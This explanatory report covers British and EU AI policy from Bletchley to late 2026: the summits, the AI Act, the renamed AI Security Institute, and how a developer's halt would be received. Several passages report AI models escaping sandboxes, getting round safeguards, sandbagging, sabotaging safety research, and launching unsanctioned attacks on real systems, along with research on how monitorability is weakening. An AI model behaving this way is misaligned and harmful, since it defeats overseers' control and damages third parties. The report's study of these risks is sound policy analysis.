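# The British and EU turn from AI safety to security and competitiveness, and how a local developer's halt would be received

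## Background: regulators, developers and kinds of halt

In 2023 Britain and the European Union were among the most active governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and set up a state institute to test advanced models. The EU was finishing the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the subject. The emphasis then shifted towards growth and security. France used the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 to promote growth and investment, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) days later, and in mid-2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The shift was never complete, and by late 2026 British ministers were again warning that AI could escape human control.

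That history bears on how the British or French government would respond if a leading developer in its country stopped work because it judged its next model too dangerous. The government might praise the decision, ignore it or try to reverse it. A *halt* here is a developer's own decision, presented as a safety decision, to stop some or all of its work on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The two developers considered are Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. The *host government* is the government of the country where a developer has its headquarters and most of its senior staff. This is Britain for Google DeepMind and France, within the EU, for Mistral.

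### Safety, security and competitiveness

In this debate, *safety* mostly concerns unintended harm, while *security* concerns deliberate harm. Safety includes accidents, social harm such as hiring software that treats applicants unfairly, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Security deals with criminals or hostile states that use a model to break into computers or design a weapon, or that steal the model itself. Governments made much the same distinction in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023. They attributed the substantial risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

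In practice, AI safety and security overlap. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This was both a failure of control and a breach of computer security. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also raises both concerns, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates misuse from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions) but prescribes protecting the weights as a safeguard against both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also combines safety and security. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the code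 requires developers to manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation.

A government that replaces "safety" with "security" may well keep loss of control among its concerns, but social harm is harder to fit under the new heading. The reason a developer gives for a halt probably also affects how officials respond. If the developer holds a model back because hackers could use it, people who work on national security will recognise the problem immediately. If it stops because it cannot tell whether its next model will obey instructions, there is no attacker to identify, and ministers have to trust the developer's judgement on a question that specialists dispute.

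*Competitiveness* is a looser word. The leaders who used it most meant a larger share of the world's AI investment, computing power and successful companies, and faster use of AI by everyone else. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment for France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, set out a plan for €200 billion across the EU, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS. Von der Leyen described leadership in AI as still "up for grabs".

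British ministers had talked about growth all along. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a UK government press release from the height of the safety period, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan said that Britain was managing AI's risks "so we can seize its transformative potential for economic growth". On that view, safety helps growth because people adopt what they trust. The argument is harder to apply to a halt, which harms the developer immediately and increases trust only later, if at all.

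### Bletchley and the AI Act

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and France, had agreed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for their safety, including by testing them. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and did not ask any developer to stop any of its work.

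In the same week the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce it had created earlier that year. The institute was to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and give ministers their own source of technical advice. It had no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The EU chose binding law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by use into four levels, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or assists in surgery. The third imposes transparency duties, and everything else is unregulated.

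A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks. The Council and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations, and it classifies models by capability instead of use. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties for "systemic risk". This chapter is the part of the law that applies directly to Gemini and Mistral's models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the chapter has applied since August 2025. The AI Omnibus, the amending regulation of 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

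### Google DeepMind and Mistral

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, began as an independent London laboratory. Google bought it in 2014, and its parent is Google's American holding company, Alphabet. On 6 August 2026, its co-founder Demis Hassabis handed over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions (relayed by the Chinese outlet 智东西 in *谷歌大调整内幕*, 2026). Hassabis stays in London, while Kavukcuoglu works from California (肖, *谷歌AI人事动荡*, 2026). A halt by Britain's leading AI laboratory would therefore need the assent of someone who works in another country and reports to Google's chief executive.

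Mistral AI has no corporate parent. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and it has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so any hold on an open-weight model has to come before publication.

### Three kinds of halt

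The mildest kind of halt is a *release hold*, in which a developer finishes a model and withholds it from some or all users. Google did this on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model. It gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts because it feared hackers would misuse it. Kavukcuoglu announced the decision, and Google offered the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

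In a *training halt*, a developer stops, or does not start, training a more capable model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, disclosed one on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had acted earlier and under more pressure. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped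 its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system.

A *full halt* would end all of a developer's work on more capable models. No leading company has done this. The nearest thing is a conditional remark in the same essay by Amodei, which Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei thinks that safe AI is possible, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same essay, which announces the delay, he also rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. Developers evidently use "pause" for something larger than a six-week delay, and a minister who reads only the headline could mistake the delay for a pause.

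The developer's stated reason is part of the definition. In the summer of 2026, Google's new flagship Gemini model ran about two months late. According to 智东西, Reuters' sources attributed the delay to weak results in coding and other skills. Such a delay can look exactly like a release hold from outside, but it is an ordinary commercial delay, and no government has to take a position on it.

### What the developers promised at Seoul

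The idea that a developer should stop in some circumstances was official policy before Britain and the EU turned towards security and competitiveness. On 21 May 2024, at the second summit in the Bletchley series, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these commitments, reproduced by the document archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses the risks of its models, including before and during training where appropriate. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it will keep risks below them. It continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below those thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

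A promise not to deploy a model is a release hold, and a promise not to develop it is a training halt. Neither is a full halt, because the promise applies only to a particular model. The British government put the clause near the top of its press release, in which Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks".

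Under the commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Governments contribute "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it faces no penalty for breaking the commitments. Bengio said at the time that regulation would have to follow.

Both developers signed, and the British list has "Google / Google DeepMind" as one entry and Mistral as another. The text defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google's promise was therefore arguably not addressed to the British government, even though that government gathered the promises. The text also defines "frontier" models as those that match or exceed the most advanced, so a developer that trails the leaders, possibly including Mistral, could say that the clause does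 not yet apply to it.

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would carry out their promises. CSIS found that many met the deadline, although none presented its framework at the summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a late 2025 list by the research organisation METR, includes twelve published frameworks, among them Google DeepMind's. Mistral was among the signatories that had published none. It has accepted a related duty by signing the EU code, under which developers of the most capable models write a safety and security framework and report on each model to the AI Office. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, lists both Google and Mistral as signatories.

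Google's current framework, of April 2026, retains the promise in a much softer form. If a model has dangerous capabilities that others could misuse, Google must reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before external release, but not before "internal deployment or further development". While development continues, Google is required only to protect the model's weights, and it can meet this requirement by matching the protection that others give to similar models. It may also count the risk of a release as low if rival models are equally capable and poorly safeguarded. If Google DeepMind follows these rules, it is far more likely to delay a release than to halt training.

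Anthropic went further and withdrew its pledge. Its 2023 policy had implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, and it removed that language on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund set out the company's argument that if it stops while others carry on, less careful developers will take the lead and it will lose the ability to do safety research. They largely accept this argument, and note that the old pledge had an escape clause and that they had doubted Anthropic would honour the pledge. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its training with no pledge requiring it to do so. The record is thin, but it suggests that a company's promises are a poor guide to whether it will halt.

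Britain had publicly asked developers for conditional halts nine months before the turn began. At Seoul, the EU had joined 27 countries in aiming for shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people make weapons or evading human oversight, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. France had the smaller role of hosting the summit at which the frameworks were due.

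### Events to December 2026, and the evidence for a forecast

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration; Britain founds the AI Safety Institute |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Google and Mistral, accept the Seoul commitments |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit; Britain renames its institute |
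| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause |
| Mid-2026 | The EU adopts the AI Omnibus |
| August 2026 | News breaks of OpenAI's pause in frontier training |
| 30 September 2026 | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public |
| October 2026 | The British government adds AI provisions to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
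| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic discloses its training delay |
| 2 December 2026 | An added AI Act ban, on "nudification" apps and similar systems, takes effect |

No European developer appears to have declared a training halt or a full halt by early December 2026, and Mistral appears to have declared no halt of any kind. The hold on Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and its head announced the hold. But Google made the announcement as an American company and turned first to the American government, so the episode is weak evidence of how Britain treats a decision made in Britain.

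Any forecast must therefore rest on indirect evidence, and each kind has a weakness. Official statements are easy to make and show what ministers want people to hear. Laws show what a government could do about a halt, but not what it would choose to do. The records of AISI and the AI Office are better evidence of where officials put their effort. Surveys measure what voters think about slowing AI down, but usually don't name a local company that would lose by it. The closest evidence is how Europeans reacted when American developers held models back, but in those cases the lost revenue and delayed research were American.

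## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France held the third summit in the Bletchley series at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Britain had capped its summit at 100 participants from 30 countries, whereas CSIS counted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. The larger guest list made agreement harder, but it suited a host that wanted to attract investors as well as diplomats. The summit produced a joint statement, speeches and very large investment pledges.

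### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

The AI Action Summit's joint text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is short and non-binding. Like the texts of the earlier summits, it covers only civil uses of AI. The table compares it with the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
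|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic harm is possible, deliberate or not; cybersecurity and biotechnology cause special concern | No mention; AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
| Testing | Developers should test their models; governments should build evaluation metrics, testing tools and public expertise | No clause on testing; a reference to the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits |
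| Growth | Inclusive growth as one benefit of AI; "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Innovation and good effects on work as priorities; observatories to study AI and jobs |
| Access | Help for developing countries in building AI capacity | Wider access as a leading priority; a platform and incubator for public-interest AI |
| Sustainability | AI as a tool for clean energy, biodiversity and climate | AI's own energy use and environmental impact |

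The two texts differ most on catastrophic risk and testing. At Bletchley, governments singled out frontier models, explaining that these models' capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The Paris statement contains nothing comparable. It does call for safe AI and commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so CSIS goes slightly too far in concluding that safety seems to have disappeared from the summit's official documents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* even presents the text as building on both earlier declarations. Still, a developer that halted and wanted official backing could quote the Bletchley Declaration directly, but could cite little from the Paris statement beyond its reference to voluntary commitments, which include those that companies made at Seoul.

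The Paris signatories expanded on access and sustainability, themes already present at Bletchley. In their statement, they noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. France and two United Nations agencies also led a separate coalition on the subject, whose 91 partners included 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). CSIS found few concrete actions in the joint statement and no substantial commitments on the environment. Governments' commitments to the new priorities were about as loose as their 2023 commitments to safety.

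### The signatories and the two refusals

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, compared with 29 at Bletchley. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, reported a slightly lower tally on the day of 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. The signatories included France, China, India, Japan and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

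The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every EU government approved the text in a vote by correspondence that opened on 5 February and closed the following evening, four days before the summit began. This speed suggests that no member state expected the text to burden it much.

The United States and Britain were the most prominent countries to refuse, and they gave different reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States insisted during drafting that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentioned the environment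 but not existential risk, which the French hosts might have left out even without American pressure.

Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal enough with "harder questions around national security". Ministers repeated this explanation almost word for word for months. Vallance (2025) gave it on 26 February in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, and added that Britain was still eager to take part in future summits. Twycross (2025) gave it on 24 July in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and noted that Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

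Several observers doubted that this fully explained the refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. A person close to the government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which is a different objection from saying that it left too much out, according to the Financial Times report copied in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. A spokesman also said that the government wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

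The official reason is plausible, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain signed, deals with the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the Paris statement has no equivalent passage. A wish to stay close to the new American administration is also plausible, and ministers may well have had both motives. Both are compatible with concern about dangerous models, so the refusal is poor evidence that Britain had dropped safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as calling the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic" and something to avoid "at all costs". The refusal is also poor evidence of how Britain would treat a company that gave up revenue for safety, because refusing to sign did the government little harm beyond some criticism.

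### Vance's warning against holding back

The American position was much clearer. In *Remarks*, his speech to the summit as US vice-president, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Towards the end he allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

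Vance was attacking regulation and did not discuss a voluntary halt by a company, but two of his arguments bear on one. He advised governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, because the rules may benefit the company more than the public. A politician who took that advice might suspect Google of presenting a commercial delay as a safety decision. Vance also warned that choosing to "hold ourselves back" would do lasting damage. If the British government tried to extend a halt by Google DeepMind to other developers, most of the companies affected would be American, and Washington would probably object in similar terms.

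### Macron and von der Leyen on simpler rules

European leaders did not go as far as Vance, but they too promised lighter rules. Macron said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) cites this remark as evidence that EU leaders had made competition their major focus instead of safety.

*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), the official transcript of his speech of 10 February, supports a narrower reading. Macron promised to "simplify" at national and European level, but his examples were authorisations and clinical trials, and he did not mention the AI Act. His main complaint was that Europe was usually "too slow". He proposed to handle data centres and approvals for AI products in the same way as the rebuilding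 of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed timetable, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. Elsewhere at the summit he defended regulation, and the BBC reported him telling delegates that "we need these rules for AI to move forward".

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) said that the AI Act gave Europe a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and that safety was "in the interest of business". She acknowledged that the EU had to make compliance easier and "cut red tape", and promised that it would. She also called the meeting the third summit "on AI safety", a description that its French hosts had dropped. Computer Weekly reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, also indicated that the EU would apply its rules in a business-friendly way.

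The promise to simplify rules has had the clearest legal consequence of anything European leaders said in Paris, because the EU postponed much of the AI Act the following year. In this case, official statements were quite a good guide to policy. But the promise was easy to keep, since many companies wanted simpler rules and the people who stood to lose from delay had little voice at the summit.

### The investment pledges and their delivery

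Macron announced the French total of €109 billion on television on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the American data-centre programme, according to Piquard's *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*. All of the money was private, came from French and foreign investors, and was to be used over several years. The state mainly contributed land, electricity and faster procedures, with Macron offering 35 sites and plentiful nuclear power. He said the summit had "confirmed" the investments, so the total may include projects that companies had already planned.

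Ten months later, the government had secured commitments from investors for nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to a La Tribune report cited in the Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. These commitments did not mean that the data centres were already operating. In January 2026 the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique (2026) described the projects as gradually taking shape.

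France collected further pledges at its Choose France investment summit in June 2026. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) reports that only €45 billion of the €93 billion announced there was firm, all of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total and reports warnings from officials and investors that electricity grid limits and slow approvals could delay delivery. These sums are separate from the Paris pledge, but the warnings matter for both, because Macron had told investors in Paris that the electricity was ready and they could simply "plug".

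Of the EU's headline figure of €200 billion, €150 billion was a pledge by a group of private investors and companies called the European AI Champions Initiative. The Commission's InvestAI plan was to add the other €50 billion. The plan included a new €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The Commission's initial contribution to the fund was to come from existing EU programmes, and member states could add money from their regional-development budgets. Von der Leyen also mentioned €10 billion for twelve smaller "AI factories", but that support already existed, and the Commission had announced seven of the sites the previous December.

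The EU plan's delivery is harder to measure than the French plan's. The €200 billion was a target for money to "mobilise", and it combined private promises with public funds, some of which the EU would have spent on digital projects anyway. New public money was certainly much less than €200 billion.

These pledges give the French government and the Commission a stake in continued development. The Commission intends the gigafactories to train very large models, which a training halt would prevent. Macron's speech also promoted Mistral by name, announcing its agreement with the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën, and urged European companies to buy European technology. According to Piquard, one of the planned data centres was Mistral's own. A halt by Mistral would therefore embarrass a president who had just told investors "let's rush", although Mistral's data centre could in principle serve other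 customers during the halt.

### The dispute over sidelining safety

Many specialists left Paris angry. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just lowered its priority. Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks or new security threats had to arrange their own meetings in hotels around the city. The organisers assigned a back room to the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had coordinated and published a week earlier. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the declaration.

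The organisers presented safety as one part of a broader agenda. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the preparatory group, described seven months of work by 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. They wrote that the group had taken a "broad lens" that included safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. Some outside experts preferred this approach. In *Expert Comment*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' emphasis on safety, though they thought Paris had missed a chance to improve global governance.

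The broader agenda was defensible, because Bletchley had covered only a narrow part of AI's effects on people. The critics are more persuasive when they object that a summit with room for 1,000 participants put the main scientific report on AI risk in a back room, which the broader agenda does not explain. Their case is weaker if they mean that officials had lost all interest in AI risk, because CSIS counted around 100 side events, including some organised by the French government, and several of the 100 dealt with loss of human control.

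### Later summits and the limits of communiqués

Disappointed by the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series and relying on existing bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the summits to continue without the safety agenda. He argued that trying to steer the next one back to Bletchley's goals would produce a confused compromise, and that governments should handle extreme risks in smaller, more technical meetings. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was called the AI Impact Summit, which kept the broad format and again left "safety" out of the title.

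Communiqués help trace these changes in priorities and show which governments will sign the same text. China and France signed at both Bletchley and Paris, while the United States and Britain signed only at Bletchley. But a signature can quickly lose its force. Fifteen months after the United States signed at Bletchley, the vice-president in a new administration mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

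Neither declaration requires a government to do anything when a developer in its country stops work. The leaders who signed them did not face the pressures that a real halt could bring, such as lost tax revenue, worried investors and a rival country about to take the lead.

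## The renamed UK institute and its work since

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the change looked like part of a strategy to align with the Trump administration. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. The institute's hiring, spending and published research make both claims easier to test than a summit statement.

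### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle presented the new name as good for both security and growth. The institute would protect Britain from people who might use AI against its "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), public confidence would connect the two aims, because people who trust AI will use it more. Michelle Donelan had made nearly the same argument for safety a year earlier.

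The new name was meant to reflect the institute's work on serious risks "with security implications". Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and whose subjects would include AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

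Ten days later Kyle defended the change in Parliament. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it brought the government into line with "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He went further in a written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), claiming that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He told Onwurah that his department would still deal with bias, but outside the Institute. It had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for biased AI, and a programme on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products are safe and reliable.

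Kyle also told Parliament that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that, besides malicious users, risks might come "from the models themselves", which effectively describes loss of control without using the term. He had left both points out of the press release. Meyer, writing before the letter, had concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". This was a fair reading of the press release, but the prediction proved wrong.

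### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, arranged by the government's new Sovereign AI unit. They would explore how Claude models could improve public services and speed up scientific research. Britain would also plan for changes to the workforce using Anthropic's Economic Index, which infers how people use AI from anonymised conversations. Meyer found no financial terms in the announcement. The government said it wanted similar deals with other developers.

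The institute had published a test of an Anthropic model only three months earlier, so the government was now a possible customer of a company whose products it examined. Amodei said in the same announcement that Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluating its models. Britain later signed memoranda with OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere as well, and Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, notes in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that all of them include commitments to work with AISI. Deals that ministers present as good for growth have therefore become one of the ways AISI gets access to models, and a minister who wanted to end the testing would have to undo part of the growth policy too.

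### The institute before and after

| Measure | Before the renaming | Since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | No comparable figure | £66 million, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (March 2026) |
| Models tested | Testing before release began by February 2024 | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Research grants | Grants of up to £200,000 each for "systemic" safety | Alignment Project: £27 million, 60 projects |
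| Research labels on its blog | Red team, human influence, safety cases | Red team, human influence, control, model transparency, chem-bio |
| Blog posts mainly on loss of control or alignment | 1 of 25 | 17 of 72 |
| Blog posts mainly on cyber, chemical or biological capabilities | 1 of 25 | 11 of 72 |
| Blog posts mainly on safeguards, data poisoning or other crime | 1 of 25 | 9 of 72 |

The technical staff has roughly tripled. A young institute would probably have grown without the name change, but a government that wanted to wind down its safety work would hardly have let it grow this much. The budget is harder to compare because AISI's *About* page gives current funding of £66 million a year but no figure for the period before 2025.

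AISI tested more than 30 models over two years of research, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2026)), lists this testing among the year's achievements in its annual report. But the total includes models that the institute tested under its old name, such as OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which it examined jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024.

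The last three rows come from the posts that AISI lists on its blog from February 2024 to late October 2026, sorted by title and summary. This is a rough measure, because many posts are announcements or describe software tools, and one post may represent a week's work or a year's. AISI also has good reason to publish little about dangerous biology. Several posts could go in more than one row, particularly those about AI agents that misbehaved during cyber tests, and moving three of these would erase the lead that loss of control has over cyber and biological work. Even so, the institute clearly publishes far more on loss of control than it did before 2025, when it was mostly announcing partnerships, explaining its methods and building tools.

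The timing of AISI's posts, more than their totals, suggests that the new name did not redirect its research towards hackers and weapons. Between the renaming and the end of 2025, AISI published seven posts mainly on loss of control or alignment and none mainly on cyber, chemical or biological capabilities, although seven others dealt with safeguards and crime. All 11 posts on those capabilities date from 2026, later than would be expected if the renaming had prompted them. By then models were rapidly getting better at hacking, as AISI observed when it tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Some of the research published in 2025 must have begun under the old name, but AISI published ten more posts on loss of control in 2026.

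AISI also carried out Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. In a separate comparison, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

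### Research on loss of control

Two months after the renaming, AISI published its first post under the label "control", its term for overseeing AI systems and limiting what they can do even if they are somewhat misaligned. It later built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers, and tried ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during testing. In 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether agents could escape from their sandboxes. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

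AISI also funds outside research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, through its Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. The total had grown as new partners joined, so British taxpayers may not be providing all of it. The fund suggests that the government understands security as more than protection from criminals and hostile states.

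On 2 December 2026 AISI published its clearest statement yet on loss of control, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The paper examines how well people can oversee AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Developers now commonly use a second language model to watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block anything harmful. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of this oversight would probably erode, and it then tracked them while testing models before release. The paper states that alignment "is not solved" and reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

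If a developer stopped training because it could no longer monitor its models, it would be citing a problem that the government's own specialists had already measured and reported publicly. Ministers could still think the developer was overreacting, but they would find it difficult to dismiss the problem as speculation.

### AISI's own accident

During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used this access against real people and organisations. A later AISI post about the incident examines why one model, Mythos 5, attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

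The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute had promised to make before restarting them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. By 1 October the institute had made these changes, with the NCSC's support, and could resume most of its evaluation work.

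AISI does not develop frontier models, and the pause delayed its work but lost it no revenue. The pause is still a rare case of a British state body stopping dangerous AI work, giving its reasons in public and naming the conditions for starting again. The NCSC's help also supports the case for the closer security links that Kyle promised in Munich, because the agents had acted outside their instructions and threatened other people's computers, so AISI needed specialists in both misaligned models and network security.

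### AISI's share of the 2026 Budget

In October 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is nearly twice its existing annual funding. The Budget's security items total about £500 million, or £479 million on the figures in Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), but AISI receives only a quarter of that.

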